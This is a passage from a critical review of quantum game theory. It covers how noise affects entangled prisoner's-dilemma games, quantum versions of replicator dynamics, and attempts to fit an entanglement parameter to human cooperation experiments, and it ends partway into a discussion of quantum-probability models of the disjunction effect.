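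*Joint Probabilities Approach to Quantum Games with Noise* argues that noise does not generically destroy entanglement, because the joint probabilities still do not factorise. But joint probabilities can fail to factorise without entanglement. In the completely dephased game, the players' qubits are not entangled when they move, yet two cooperators read CC half the time and DD half the time. If their readings were independent, they would read CC only a quarter of the time. Two players who toss one shared coin produce the same pattern.

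### Noise that affects both players together

So far the noise has acted on each qubit independently. Suppose instead that it flips the phase of all the qubits at once, reversing the sign of each qubit's D amplitude. With two players, the DD part changes sign twice, which leaves the state unchanged, but with three players the DDD part changes sign three times, so the noise still damages the state.

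This may explain why published results for two and three players differ. According to the 2013 study, Nawaz and Toor found that perfectly correlated noise has no effect on the two-player dilemma. *Noise effects in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma quantum game* (2009) found that with three players, correlation offsets some of the loss in payoffs, but some of the noise's effect remains even when the correlation is perfect. The equilibrium did not change.

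### Noise that changes the readings

Dephasing does not change the probabilities of reading C and D if nothing else happens to the qubit, but other kinds of noise do. Complete depolarisation makes each qubit fully random, so every pair of moves gives each player an expected payoff of 2.25. Under amplitude damping, a qubit in state D decays to C, much as an excited atom loses its energy.

Thomas and Balakrishnan found that complete amplitude damping gives both players a payoff of 3 whatever they do, and described this as a classical cooperative outcome. The payoff arises because both qubits have decayed to the state that the referee counts as C, not because the players have cooperated. If the referee counted that state as D, both players would get 1. In the EWL scheme, the inverse gate would turn CC into an equal mixture of CC and DD at full entanglement, so both would get 2 on average.

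Their results for p = 0.5 also show that the first test works only without noise. With no entanglement, a defector's qubit has decayed back to C half the time when the referee reads it. On average, a defector who meets a cooperator then gets 4 instead of 5, and two defectors get 2.25 each. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but players gain less by defecting.

If the qubits start in DD, the players' choices stop mattering at p = 0.5, well before the damping is complete. Each qubit is then equally likely to be in C or D when the player receives it, so flipping it doesn't change those odds. Every pair of moves gives a payoff of about 2.69.

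*Decoherence-controlled collective criticality in a two-dimensional quantum Stag Hunt* (Tah, 2026) compares all three kinds of noise. In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 while the defector gets 3, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Tah placed the players on a square grid and allowed only the strategies Q and D.

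Without noise, neither D nor Q has an overall advantage at sin²γ = 1/6. Dephasing and depolarisation at noise level p both raise this balance point to 1/(6 − 5p). Dephasing doesn't change neighbours' tendency to match each other, whereas depolarisation multiplies it by (1 − p)². At the level of randomness in the players' choices that Tah simulated, the switch from mostly D to mostly Q under depolarisation is abrupt when p is below about 0.233 and gradual above that. Along the line where neither move has an advantage, the qubit pairs remain entangled up to p ≈ 0.281, so at this level of randomness the switch becomes gradual before the entanglement disappears.

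The timing of amplitude damping also matters. If the damping comes before the moves, the balance point exists at every strength. If it comes after them, the balance point reaches γ = 0 at p = 1/3, and above that value Q has the advantage even without entanglement, because the noise often turns defections into cooperation. Noise can therefore produce a result that a modeller might attribute to γ. Tah also notes that the grid remains an ordinary classical system and that the quantum part only determines the strength of the interactions.

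Values of p from different papers are not directly comparable. Tah applies the noise once, so p = 0.1 leaves 90% of the interference. In Flitney and Abbott's calculation, the same value leaves 66%.

### Noise with a memory

Recent work has examined non-Markovian noise, whose effect depends on what happened earlier. *Quantum games under Markovian and non-Markovian quantum noise regime* (2024) added noise with and without memory to the EWL scheme. *The possibility of fairly mitigating penalties in the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) studied classical noise and found that the payoffs also depend on the players' starting states. If both start in the same state and use a quantum form of defection, they get equal payoffs, no higher than ordinary cooperation allows. If they start in different states, the payoffs oscillate over time, and one player gains at the other's expense.

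*Influence of quantum operators on quantum mutant strategies in noisy prisoner's dilemma* (2025) examines how the players' gate and the noise affect whether mutants with quantum moves can invade. Without noise, the mutants could invade under many gates. For two of the gates, noise without memory made no difference, but strong depolarisation with memory prevented invasion. For a third gate, mutants with a single adjustable angle could not invade under two kinds of memoryless noise.

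Such results hold only for the gate and noise studied. In Flitney and Abbott's model at full entanglement, an ordinary cooperator earns 2.5 − 2.5κ against a defector, while a defector earns 2 − κ against another defector. Even ordinary cooperators can therefore invade defectors when dephasing reduces κ below 1/3.

### Quantum versions of the replicator equation

All these calculations add noise to the game, and the resulting payoffs can then be used in the ordinary replicator equation. Another approach makes the population equation itself quantum.

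Early proposals relied on a resemblance between equations. *Quantum Games Entropy* rewrites the replicator equation to look like the von Neumann equation, which describes how an isolated quantum system changes over time. *Quantum Replicator Dynamics* concludes from this resemblance that the von Neumann equation is the quantum version of the replicator equation. But the replicator equation is nonlinear, because payoffs depend on the population, while the von Neumann equation is linear, as *Quantum Games Entropy* acknowledges. If the forces on an isolated system with finitely many states are fixed, the system keeps returning close to where it started, so it cannot settle into universal defection unless it starts at rest. *Doves and hawks in economics revisited* (2009) made the forces depend on payoffs but left simulation to future work.

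*Strategic Superposition and Replicator Dynamics* (2026) contains a proof that the ordinary equation returns in a limit. It models firms that have not yet decided on a strategy as being in a superposition of strategies. A matrix ρ describes the population. Its diagonal entries are the shares of the strategies, and its off-diagonal entries, the coherences, record how far firms remain undecided. The matrix changes at the rate

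dρ/dt = −i(Hρ − ρH) + decoherence + selection

The first term represents deliberation, and H sets its strength. Decoherence shrinks the off-diagonal entries but does not change the shares. Selection changes the shares according to the replicator equation.

If Γ is the slowest rate at which the coherences decay, the shares obey

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + O(‖H‖²/Γ)

where the last term means an error of at most some constant times ‖H‖²/Γ. Deliberation creates coherences at a rate of about ‖H‖, and they decay at rate Γ, so they settle at a size of about ‖H‖/Γ. Deliberation then converts them back into changes in the shares, which brings in a second factor of ‖H‖.

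With two strategies, the correction has a simple form. If h is the off-diagonal entry of H, and x is the share of one strategy, the leading correction to dx/dt is

(2h²/Γ)(1 − 2x)

Ordinary mutation at rate 2h²/Γ in each direction would add the same term. In the prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs, this term keeps about 3% of the population cooperating when h = 1 and Γ = 60, and about 0.3% when Γ = 600.

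The preprint reports a test of the equation on a hawk–dove game whose ordinary stable population is two-thirds hawks. Without decoherence or selection, the population oscillated. With decoherence alone, it went to half hawks, as it would under random switching. With both decoherence and selection, the stable share of hawks was below two-thirds but rose toward it as the decoherence rate increased from 2 to 8 to 60.

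Both the preprint and the 2013 study of collective dephasing use γ for a decoherence rate. The preprint's population becomes classical when γ is large, whereas the EWL game is ordinary for all moves when its entanglement parameter, also written γ, is zero. The preprint's theorem does not apply to the EWL game because the preprint's model has ordinary payoffs and no entanglement between players. In the dilemma, strong decoherence in the preprint's population equation leads back to universal defection, but strong dephasing inside every fully entangled EWL game leads to a population of half cooperators and half defectors.

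The preprint's selection term is a modelling choice. The author lists two open problems: finding all the conditions under which the equation keeps ρ a valid quantum state, and estimating H and the decoherence rate from market data.

### How gradually the ordinary game returns

As γ approaches zero, every payoff in the EWL scheme smoothly approaches its ordinary value. Whether the stable population also changes smoothly depends on the game and the permitted moves. In the prisoner's dilemma with C, D and Q, everybody still defects until γ reaches its first threshold, so a small amount of entanglement has no long-run effect. With E allowed, the effect starts as soon as γ rises above zero, but at γ = 0.1 only 0.5% of readings are cooperative. Selection between D and E is also weak, so the population takes about 100 time units to approach the half-and-half mix, while ordinary cooperators almost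 disappear by time 5. A simulation that ends early could therefore miss this change.

In the coordination game that Iqbal and Abbott studied, the quantum counterpart of a coin toss becomes an ESS under two-angle moves as soon as γ exceeds zero. Its invasion barrier, (sin γ)/2, rises smoothly from zero, so a modeller who reports an ESS at small γ should also report the barrier.

### What a modeller must add separately

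Setting γ to zero in a well-mixed EWL model gives one round of the dilemma between strangers. Changing γ does not add repeated meetings, kinship or fixed neighbours, which have their own parameters.

A model of repeated play must include the chance w of meeting again and strategies that respond to earlier rounds. Iqbal (2004), in *Studies in the Theory of Quantum Games*, points out that players in repeated games have information that players in a single round lack, and builds a separate two-stage version of the quantum dilemma. Adding entanglement to a single round does not give players that information.

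Kinship shows how the parameters can combine. Suppose each player in the donation game adds r times the partner's payoff to their own. Choosing Q over D then changes the total by

(1 − r)(b + c) sin²γ + rb − c

At γ = 0 this expression is positive when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. At r = 0 it gives the usual entanglement threshold. With b = 3 and c = 1, Q is favoured among strangers when sin²γ exceeds 1/4. Among half-siblings (r = 1/4) the threshold falls to 1/12, though kinship alone would not be enough to favour Q.

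The right baseline for a quantum simulation on a network is the ordinary game on the same network, with the same copying rule. Clusters of cooperators can survive on some networks without entanglement, so comparing the simulation with the well-mixed replicator equation would attribute to γ cooperation that the network produces.

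## Fitting an entanglement parameter to human cooperation data

A physicist sets γ by adjusting equipment, but a modeller who applies the EWL scheme to people has to infer it, or at least its effects, from their behaviour. Hanauske, Bernius and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental Validation of Quantum Game Theory*, tried to do this with data from two experiments in which people played ordinary prisoner's dilemmas for money. Other researchers had asked subjects to play an explicitly quantum version, but Hanauske and colleagues regard the whole of any real game as a quantum game, so their subjects only had to choose between C and D.

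Hanauske and colleagues took one of the experiments from an early version of *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011). Computers paired undergraduates anonymously and at random within groups of 20. Each pair played the same payoff table repeatedly, and after every round the game continued with a fixed probability. There were six tables, and subjects earned between 15 and 25 euros.

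Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran the other experiment with 266 students at New York University. They used three payoff tables that differed only in R. Each group played with a single table, and its members changed partners between 23 and 77 times. Both teams varied the continuation probability, but Hanauske and colleagues used only the games in which it was 0.75, which last four rounds on average.

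### An index with γ averaged out

Hanauske and colleagues did not estimate γ. They built an index, N, intended to rank payoff tables by how much cooperation they produce. Suppose that both players use Q and one of them switches to another move from the two-angle set. The switch usually costs the player something, and the loss can be averaged over all the moves in the set. A player who leaves mutual D has an average loss too. Subtracting the loss from leaving D from the loss from leaving Q gives a number, N(γ), which is high when Q is the safer habit. Adding up N(γ) over all values of γ from 0 to π/2, with equal weight, gives

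N = (π³/32) [S − T + 5(R − P)]

For the standard payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the bracket is 5 and N is about 4.8. Since γ is no longer in the formula, N depends only on the payoffs. It can be used to rank games but not to predict a cooperation rate.

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had proposed a simpler index for the same purpose in the 1960s:

K = (R − P)/(T − S)

K measures the gain from mutual cooperation relative to the gap between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. It is closely related to N, which is proportional to (T − S)(5K − 1). The table lists both indices for all nine games. Games B1 to B6 come from Blonski and colleagues, with the cooperation rates that Hanauske and colleagues give. Games D1 to D3 and their cooperation rates come from Dal Bó and Fréchette.

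| Game | T, R, P, S | Cooperation | N | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 100, 90, 80, 70 | 21.4% | 19.4 | 0.33 |
| B2 | 100, 90, 80, 0 | 2.8% | −48.5 | 0.10 |
| B3 | 130, 90, 70, 30 | 15.4% | 0 | 0.20 |
| B4 | 100, 90, 70, 0 | 13.4% | 0 | 0.20 |
| B5 | 120, 90, 50, 0 | 37.0% | 77.5 | 0.33 |
| B6 | 140, 90, 30, 0 | 37.6% | 155.0 | 0.43 |
| D1 | 50, 32, 25, 12 | 20.3% | −2.9 | 0.18 |
| D2 | 50, 40, 25, 12 | 58.7% | 35.9 | 0.39 |
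| D3 | 50, 48, 25, 12 | 76.4% | 74.6 | 0.61 |

N ranks games B1 to B6 in order of their cooperation rates, except that it ties B3 and B4. K gives the same ranking but also ties B1 and B5. The correlation with the cooperation rates is 0.94 for N and 0.93 for K. In games D1 to D3, N and K give the same ranking, as would any index that increases with R.

Hanauske and colleagues separated B3 from B4 by the value of γ at which mutual D stops being an equilibrium. A lower value predicts more cooperation, and B3, which has the lower value, did have slightly more. The same rule would not help with K's extra tie, between B1 and B5, because it predicts more cooperation in B1, although B5 actually had far more.

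### The comparison with classical theory

The abstract of the 2008 paper describes the quantum indicators as more precise than classical predictions. An earlier version, which Hanauske, Bernius and colleagues (2007) posted under the same title, claimed only that they were at least as good. The main classical rival in both versions is a threshold due to Blonski and colleagues, δ*. Their theory predicts cooperation when the continuation probability exceeds

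δ* = (T − S − R + P)/(T − S)

which is simply 1 − K. Ranking games by δ* is therefore the same as ranking them by K.

Hanauske and colleagues found it remarkable that δ* closely resembles one of their quantum indicators, γ*, the value of γ at which N(γ) is zero. Their formula for γ* simplifies to

sin²γ* = 2(1 − K)/(3 + K)

so γ* depends on nothing but K either. The resemblance is a consequence of the algebra.

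Their entries for game B6 are also inconsistent. The quantum indicators use the listed P = 30, but the two classical thresholds printed beside them, 0.625 and 0.786, are the values for P = 60. With P = 30, the classical threshold δ* is 0.571, the lowest of the six games, and correctly predicts the most cooperation in B6. If P was really 60, N would drop from 155 to 9.7 and wrongly rank B6 third.

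The discrepancy is larger for the other experiment. Hanauske and colleagues give cooperation rates of 7.6%, 22.1% and 28.7% for D1 to D3, about three-eighths of the rates that Dal Bó and Fréchette report, and do not explain the difference. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016), which combines data from many experiments, lists the higher rates.

The order of the three games is the same with either set of rates, but the comparison between the experiments changes. Hanauske and colleagues plotted all nine games against N, saw that the subjects of Blonski and colleagues always cooperated somewhat more, and suggested that these subjects were slightly more entangled on average. With the original rates, the difference is large and in the opposite direction. B5 and D3 have almost the same N, but cooperation was 37% in B5 and 76% in D3.

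The rates also determine which index looks better. Across all nine games, the lower rates give a correlation of 0.93 for N and 0.77 for K. The original rates give 0.61 for N and 0.93 for K. (Hanauske and colleagues do caution that N is suited only to comparing games played under the same conditions.)

### What the ranking depends on

N separates B1 from B5 only because it includes the factor T − S, which is 30 in B1 and 120 in B5. This factor depends on the units of payoff. If every payoff in B1 were multiplied by five and each point were worth a fifth as much money, the subjects would face the same decision and K would not change, but N would rise from 19 to 97, moving B1 above B5.

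Larger stakes may well affect behaviour, but to capture that effect, N should be calculated from payoffs in money. Dal Bó and Fréchette state in the 2011 version of their paper that a point was worth 0.6 cents. With payoffs in dollars, N for game D3 is 0.45 instead of 74.6.

The choice of moves also affects N. The 5 in its formula comes from averaging over the two-angle set, which excludes E. If the average instead runs evenly over every one-qubit operation, the bracket becomes S − T + 3(R − P). This is 0 for both B1 and B5, which removes the one advantage N had over K in that experiment.

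So does the weight given to each value of γ. Hanauske and colleagues accept that people in a given experiment will have a particular distribution of entanglement, and that the index should use it. For simplicity they weighted all values equally. The distribution enters the calculation only through f, the average value of sin²γ, and the index is proportional to

(T − S) [f(3 + K) − 2(1 − K)]

Equal weights give f = 1/2. The index ranks B1 below B5 and above B3 and B4, matching the data, only if f is between 0.40 and about 0.55. With less entanglement, B1 ranks above B5, and with more, it ranks below B3 and B4.

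### A one-shot model of repeated play

The EWL scheme describes a single round, whereas the subjects played several rounds with the same partner. Hanauske and colleagues acknowledge this and use the average cooperation rate over all rounds. N therefore ignores the continuation probability, which had a large effect on the students in New York:

| R | Cooperation when the continuation probability is 0.5 | When it is 0.75 |
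|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.8% | 20.3% |
| 40 | 18.0% | 58.7% |
| 48 | 35.3% | 76.4% |

Both entries in each row have the same N. Hanauske and colleagues propose that a longer expected game increases the players' entanglement to explain such differences. Ordinary game theory explains them more directly, because a defector stands to lose more future cooperation in a longer game.

The proposal implies that f is higher in longer games, which could be tested. If f started at 1/2, a rise of slightly more than 0.05 would push B1 below B3 and B4. Blonski and colleagues also ran games with continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.875, so the ranking at 0.875 could be compared with the one at 0.75.

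Experience also changed behaviour, even though the payoffs and the continuation probability stayed the same. In the D2 sessions, subjects cooperated in 26% of rounds in their first repeated game, against 59% over the whole session. A modeller who attributes cooperation to entanglement would have to assume that the entanglement parameter increased during the session.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that subjects in D2 were about 34 percentage points more likely to open a new game by cooperating if their previous partner had opened by cooperating. The subjects seem to have been learning what to expect from other participants.

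### Entanglement as empathy

Hanauske and colleagues represent people's thoughts as quantum strategies in an abstract space. Entanglement in that space might reflect a player's ability to empathise with the other's way of thinking, an ability that may come from a similar history or culture. They do not claim that their subjects' brains were entangled, which they say decoherence rules out. They add that the design of an experiment, or even what the experimenter tells the subjects, could change the distribution of entanglement in a group.

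The empathy reading fits the mathematics better than one might expect. The match between tan²γ and Hamilton's r in the donation game extends to every payoff table. With r = tan²γ, Q's lead over D against a defector, divided by cos²γ, is

(S + rT) − (P + rP)

This is what a player gains by cooperating with a defector in the ordinary game if the player adds r times the partner's payoff to their own. Against a Q player, Q's lead over D similarly becomes (R + rR) − (T + rS), the gain from cooperating with a cooperator. A player choosing between D and Q at a given γ therefore has the same incentives, apart from a positive factor, as an ordinary player who chooses between D and C and gives the partner's payoff weight r.

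The equilibria of the two games therefore match. For example, a flip probability of sin²γ = 0.3 corresponds to r = 0.43. At γ = π/4, players value the partner's payoff as much as their own. As γ approaches π/2, their own payoff stops mattering to them.

With the C, D and Q moves that Hanauske and colleagues use, the ordinary empathy term r therefore predicts any equilibrium behaviour that a γ representing empathy predicts. This equivalence fails if the players can also play E, but then mutual Q is no longer an equilibrium.

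One earlier data set, by Murnighan and Roth (1983), did not agree well with the quantum indicators. Hanauske and colleagues think this is because the subjects played against a computer program, and entanglement requires two people. The explanation is consistent with their reading, but they offered it after seeing the poor fit. An experimenter could test it by giving two groups the same payoff tables and rules, pairing one group with people and the other with a program, and checking whether N ranks the tables correctly only for the group playing people.

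Hanauske (2011) describes the work on these experiments more modestly, as first steps towards an experimental confirmation, in *Evolutionäre Quanten-Spieltheorie im Kontext sozio-ökonomischer Systeme*, a dissertation that collects the group's papers.

### Open-access publishing and the financial crisis

In two other applications, the group inferred the amount of entanglement from a single known outcome rather than from an index or cooperation rates.

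*Quantum Game Theory and Open Access Publishing* asks why physicists and mathematicians make their papers freely available while most other researchers do not, even though many approve of the idea. Its prisoner's dilemma version uses payoffs chosen to illustrate the dilemma. Two researchers who publish openly get 4 each, two who publish traditionally get 3 each, and if only one publishes openly, that one gets 1 and the other 5. Mutual Q becomes an equilibrium at γ = π/6, and mutual traditional publishing stops being one at π/4. The paper concludes that physicists and mathematicians are strongly entangled and that other disciplines lack entanglement.

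The paper itself suggests a classical explanation. Its payoffs describe fields where journals refuse papers that are already free online. According to the paper, physicists put their papers on a public server and often also submit them to journals. If a physicist loses no reputation by posting and gains none at the other's expense by not posting, each gets 4 if both post and 3 otherwise. Posting is then never worse than not posting, even without entanglement.

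*Doves and hawks in economics revisited* models investment bankers as hawks, who sell risky products aggressively, and doves, who do not. In the riskiest market it considers, a hawk who meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets nothing, two doves get 1.5 each, and two hawks lose 7.5 each. About a third of the bankers are hawks in the ordinary stable population. When γ is above 0.99, a population of Q players, who all behave as doves, is also stable. Bankers took large risks before the crash of 2008, so Hanauske and co-authors infer that there was little or no entanglement among them.

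They interpret γ here as the influence of moral standards, law, education and shared experience, and φ, the phase angle that a player chooses, as the attention a banker gives to that influence. They recommend raising γ by teaching better values, strengthening public disapproval of aggressive behaviour, and changing bonus schemes by law.

These are ordinary policy proposals, and at least the last of them would act on the payoffs directly. If new rules cut a hawk's premium from 5 to below 1.5, doves would resist hawks in the ordinary game. Getting the same result through γ would require reversing the two bankers' moves in 70% of meetings between a hawk and a Q player. It is hard to see what event in a financial market would correspond to such a reversal.

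### When a fitted parameter has content

Nobody could have been surprised by these values of γ, because the authors derived them from the outcomes they wanted to explain. A value of γ tells us something about people if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone can measure it without looking at the cooperation it is meant to explain.
2. It carries over unchanged to new payoffs.
3. It predicts better than a classical model with as many adjustable parameters.

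Hanauske and colleagues have not tried to meet the first condition. An experimenter could give subjects an empathy questionnaire before they play if γ represents empathy, or record their backgrounds if it represents shared culture. The modeller would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for converting the result into a value of γ.

The experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette provides a simple test of the second. Students from the same university played D1, D2 and D3 with the same continuation probability, so their average empathy and shared culture should have been about the same in all three. Suppose, as Hanauske and colleagues do, that a one-shot model can be applied to the average cooperation rate, and that the population is at an equilibrium mixture of D and Q. In D1 the share of Q players is then (38 sin²γ − 13)/5. The observed rate of 20% requires sin²γ = 0.37, or γ ≈ 0.65. The same γ gives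 these predictions for the other two games:

| Game | Observed cooperation | Predicted with γ from D1 | γ needed to fit this game |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 20% | 20% | 0.65 |
| D2 | 59% | 100% | 0.58 |
| D3 | 76% | 100% | 0.36 |

The γ needed to fit the data falls as cooperation rises, so the people who cooperated most would have to be the least entangled. The mixtures that match D2 and D3 are also unstable, because if the share of Q players rose slightly, the whole population would move to Q.

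Allowing E makes the fit worse because cooperation in the symmetric equilibria then never exceeds 50%, which is below the rates in D2 and D3.

For the third condition, the fair comparison is with a classical model that has one adjustable parameter. The ordinary game with an empathy term needs r = 0.58 to match D1 and then predicts 100% in D2 and D3, exactly as the quantum model does. A cruder rule, which sets the cooperation rate to a constant times K, has errors less than half as large on average as those of either model. The constant that fits D1 is 1.1, and the rule then predicts 43% for D2 and 67% for D3. However, it has no theory behind it and would fail if the continuation probability changed.

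### Classical predictors of cooperation

Some classical models, such as the threshold δ*, have no fitted parameters. At a continuation probability of 0.75, δ* predicts cooperation when K exceeds 0.25, which holds for B1, B5, B6, D2 and D3 but not for the other four games. Cooperation rates were between 21% and 76% in those five games and between 3% and 20% in the other four.

Blonski and colleagues report that δ* had strong predictive power in their own experiment. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) linked δ* to an equilibrium that exists above this threshold, in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and otherwise choose at random.

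Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in the published version of their paper, developed a related predictor that varies continuously. A player compares always defecting with a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for ever. The better choice depends on how likely the partner is to use the cooperative strategy. The payoffs and the continuation probability determine the lowest probability at which cooperating is worthwhile:

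| Continuation probability | R | Lowest probability at which cooperating pays | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | never pays | 9.8% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 20.3% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 35.3% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 58.7% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 76.4% |

The predictor ranks the six treatments correctly except for one pair, whose cooperation rates differ by about two percentage points. It also captures the effect of the continuation probability, which N leaves out. It does less well on games B1 to B6, where it ranks B1 slightly ahead of B5 and B4 ahead of B3, the reverse of the observed order.

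Payoffs alone are not enough to explain how often people cooperate. Among the thirty game designs that Nay and Vorobeychik compiled, thirteen have a K of 0.33, and cooperation in them ranges from 12% to 57%. The designs differ in expected length, in whether the number of rounds is fixed, and in whether payoffs involve chance. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when repetition makes it possible in equilibrium.

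Nay and Vorobeychik fitted their model to 168,386 decisions. It consists of two logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability of cooperating. One predicts a player's opening move from K, from a second payoff ratio, (R − S)/(T − S), and from features of the design such as the continuation probability. The other predicts later moves and also uses what both players did in the previous round. To test the model, they fitted the weights to twenty-nine of the thirty game designs and predicted the decisions in the one left out, repeating this for each design.

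The model predicted 86% of decisions correctly and assigned higher probability to the observed decisions than an established model of learning in games did. It meets the first two conditions because its inputs come from the design of the experiment or from earlier moves, and because its weights carry over to designs it was not fitted to.

However, the model reached 86% when given the players' actual previous moves, and people who have just cooperated with each other tend to continue. It also has about 25 weights, so a quantum model with a single γ should not be expected to match it. The weights summarise behaviour without explaining why people cooperate, so the model would be of limited help in situations unlike those experiments.

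Valerio Capraro's 2013 model of one-shot social dilemmas is closer in form to the EWL game. Its players forecast how the game would go if they formed coalitions, then act on the most optimistic forecast. The model uses the payoffs to predict a rate of cooperation without repeated meetings, so it is a natural alternative to a γ fitted to one-shot games, where N&V's later-round data would be of no use.

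The thirty designs would also allow a proper test of γ. A modeller could choose the value that best fits twenty-nine of them, predict the thirtieth, and repeat this for each design, as Nay and Vorobeychik did. If the moves are C, D and Q and the prediction is an equilibrium, the score will equal that of the ordinary game with an empathy term, because every γ below π/2 has a matching r.

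## Testing for effects that only quantum theory allows

Several teams have built the quantum game on physical devices and compared the payoffs with theory. Others have tested quantum models on people, either by having them play a simulated quantum game or by applying quantum probability to choices in the ordinary dilemma. Experiments that are closer to ordinary choices measure entanglement less directly.

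### Games on quantum devices

In the magnetic resonance experiment of Du and colleagues, both players used D at the six lowest settings of γ, one used D and the other Q at the next two, and both used Q at the remaining eleven. The game took less than 0.3 seconds, while the spins kept their phase relations for about 3 seconds, so decoherence had little time to act. Du and colleagues attributed the remaining errors mainly to an uneven magnetic field and imperfect radio pulses.

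The 2018 review *Quantum Games* points out that machines of this kind cannot start in a pure quantum state. The sample contains a vast number of molecules whose spins point almost at random, and experimenters can only make the average signal behave as if every pair had started in |CC⟩. The measured payoffs match those that entangled pairs would give, but they do not prove that the individual pairs were entangled.

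Prevedel, Stefanov and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental realization of a quantum game on a one-way quantum computer*, used photons partly to avoid this ambiguity. They prepared four entangled photons. Measuring two of them at chosen angles carried out the players' moves on the other two, which went to the referee. The state's fidelity to the ideal one was 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. States without genuine four-photon entanglement cannot exceed 0.5, so this experiment did verify the entanglement. The payoffs for all 16 combinations of C, D, Q and a move halfway between C and Q agreed well with theory. Prevedel and colleagues did not vary the amount of entanglement.

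Their game is not the EWL game, however. Working through their states for each pair of moves gives these ideal payoffs to the row player:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Prevedel and colleagues present mutual D, an equilibrium that gives each player 3, as resolving the dilemma, but when both players use D, the referee reads C for both. With only C and D available, the players get 3 each if they match and 1 each if they do not, so there was no dilemma for Q to resolve. The design came from *Hybrid cluster state proposal for a quantum game*, which requires the design to reproduce the ordinary game only when the referee removes the entangling steps.

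More recent experiments use programmable quantum processors. In *Experimental Implementation of the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma on NISQ Hardware*, Díaz Agreda, Andrade Hoyos and colleagues (2026) ran a game for two to nine players on an IBM machine. If at least one player volunteers, everybody gets 2, and the volunteers share a cost of 1. The processor entangled the qubits as strongly as possible, and every player made the same preset move, which is related to Q and should make all of them volunteer. The team ran the circuit 20 times for each number of players, with 2,048 measurements per run.

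After correction for measurement errors, the processor produced the intended state with a fidelity above 70% even for nine players. The average payoff exceeded that of the ordinary game's symmetric equilibrium by about 0.17 with two players and by 0.24 to 0.28 with nine. Díaz Agreda and colleagues conclude that the quantum advantage in average payoff is robust to noise.

The payoff rule makes this a weak test. Because the volunteers always share the same total cost, the average payoff with N players is 2 − 1/N times the probability that at least one volunteers. A broken machine that returned random readings would do well:

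| Players | Ordinary equilibrium | Ideal quantum game | Random readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.500 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.377 | 1.667 | 1.458 |
| 9 | 1.416 | 1.889 | 1.885 |

With three or more players, beating the ordinary equilibrium is therefore no evidence of entanglement. The fidelity is more informative.

*Quantum Advantage in Trading*, by a team at Duke and other universities, reports equilibria with higher payoffs in games run on an ion-trap computer. According to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Strategy Shows Payoff in Financial Games Played on Real Quantum Computer* (2025), the games included the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and a quantum logic gate acted as referee. Traders could obtain those payoffs only if their market contained such a referee.

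As in Du and colleagues' experiment, the later teams chose the moves themselves, so their results are not evidence about cooperation.

### People playing by quantum rules

Chen and Hogg (2006), in *How Well Do People Play a Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma?*, let people choose their own moves in the game. They wanted to know whether entanglement could help groups pay for shared goods. *A Practical Quantum Mechanism for the Public Goods Game* (Chen, Hogg and Beausoleil, 2003) had already presented a scheme for many players that needs only pairs of entangled particles, but such a scheme works only if people without training in physics respond to its incentives.

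The subjects played in a laboratory while a computer simulated the qubits. They earned nearly the payoffs that theory predicts, although they did not play the predicted equilibrium, in which players choose their moves at random. Their results were closer to theory than results from the ordinary game were.

Average payoffs can match those of an equilibrium even when nobody is playing it. In the four-move game at full entanglement, if a large group is split equally into players who always choose C, D, Q or E, the average payoff is 2.25, the same as in the equilibrium where everybody chooses at random. Game theory also does badly on the ordinary dilemma, since it predicts no cooperation in a single round, whereas people often cooperate. *Experiments with Probabilistic Quantum Auctions* (2007), a later study with human bidders, gives this tendency to cooperate as a reason not to rely on game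 theory alone when judging quantum mechanisms.

The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people handle an enlarged game, but it cannot show an effect of entanglement, because the computer received both moves and calculated the result. An experimenter could separate the effect of the quantum description from that of the payoffs by giving one group the description and another group the same payoffs as a printed table. If both groups behaved alike, the payoffs alone would explain the cooperation.

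### Cooperating more when the other's move is unknown

Psychologists have applied quantum theory to the ordinary dilemma for a different reason. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported that people cooperated more when they did not know the other player's move than when they knew it, whichever move it was. They called this the disjunction effect. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025), in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, give the rates from that study and from a replication by Busemeyer and Matthews:

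| Share of players who cooperated | Shafir and Tversky | Busemeyer and Matthews |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the other had defected | 3% | 9% |
| Knew that the other had cooperated | 16% | 16% |
| Did not know | 37% | 34% |

The other player must have either cooperated or defected. By the law of total probability, the cooperation rate when players don't know the other's move should be an average of the two rates when they do, weighted by how likely each move seems to them. In the first study, it should lie between 3% and 16%.

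This reasoning assumes that learning the other's move changes only what a player believes, but learning it may also change how the player decides. Shafir and Tversky argued that the reasons for defecting are clear once the other's move is known and hard to see before then. Classical probability allows a person to reason differently in different situations.

Pothos and Busemeyer, in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, proposed that the two possibilities interfere. Their model describes the mind of one player and has four amplitudes, one for each combination of the player's belief about the other's move and the player's own action. A decision takes three steps:

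1. If the player knows the other's move, the amplitudes for the opposite belief become zero. Otherwise all four stay in play.
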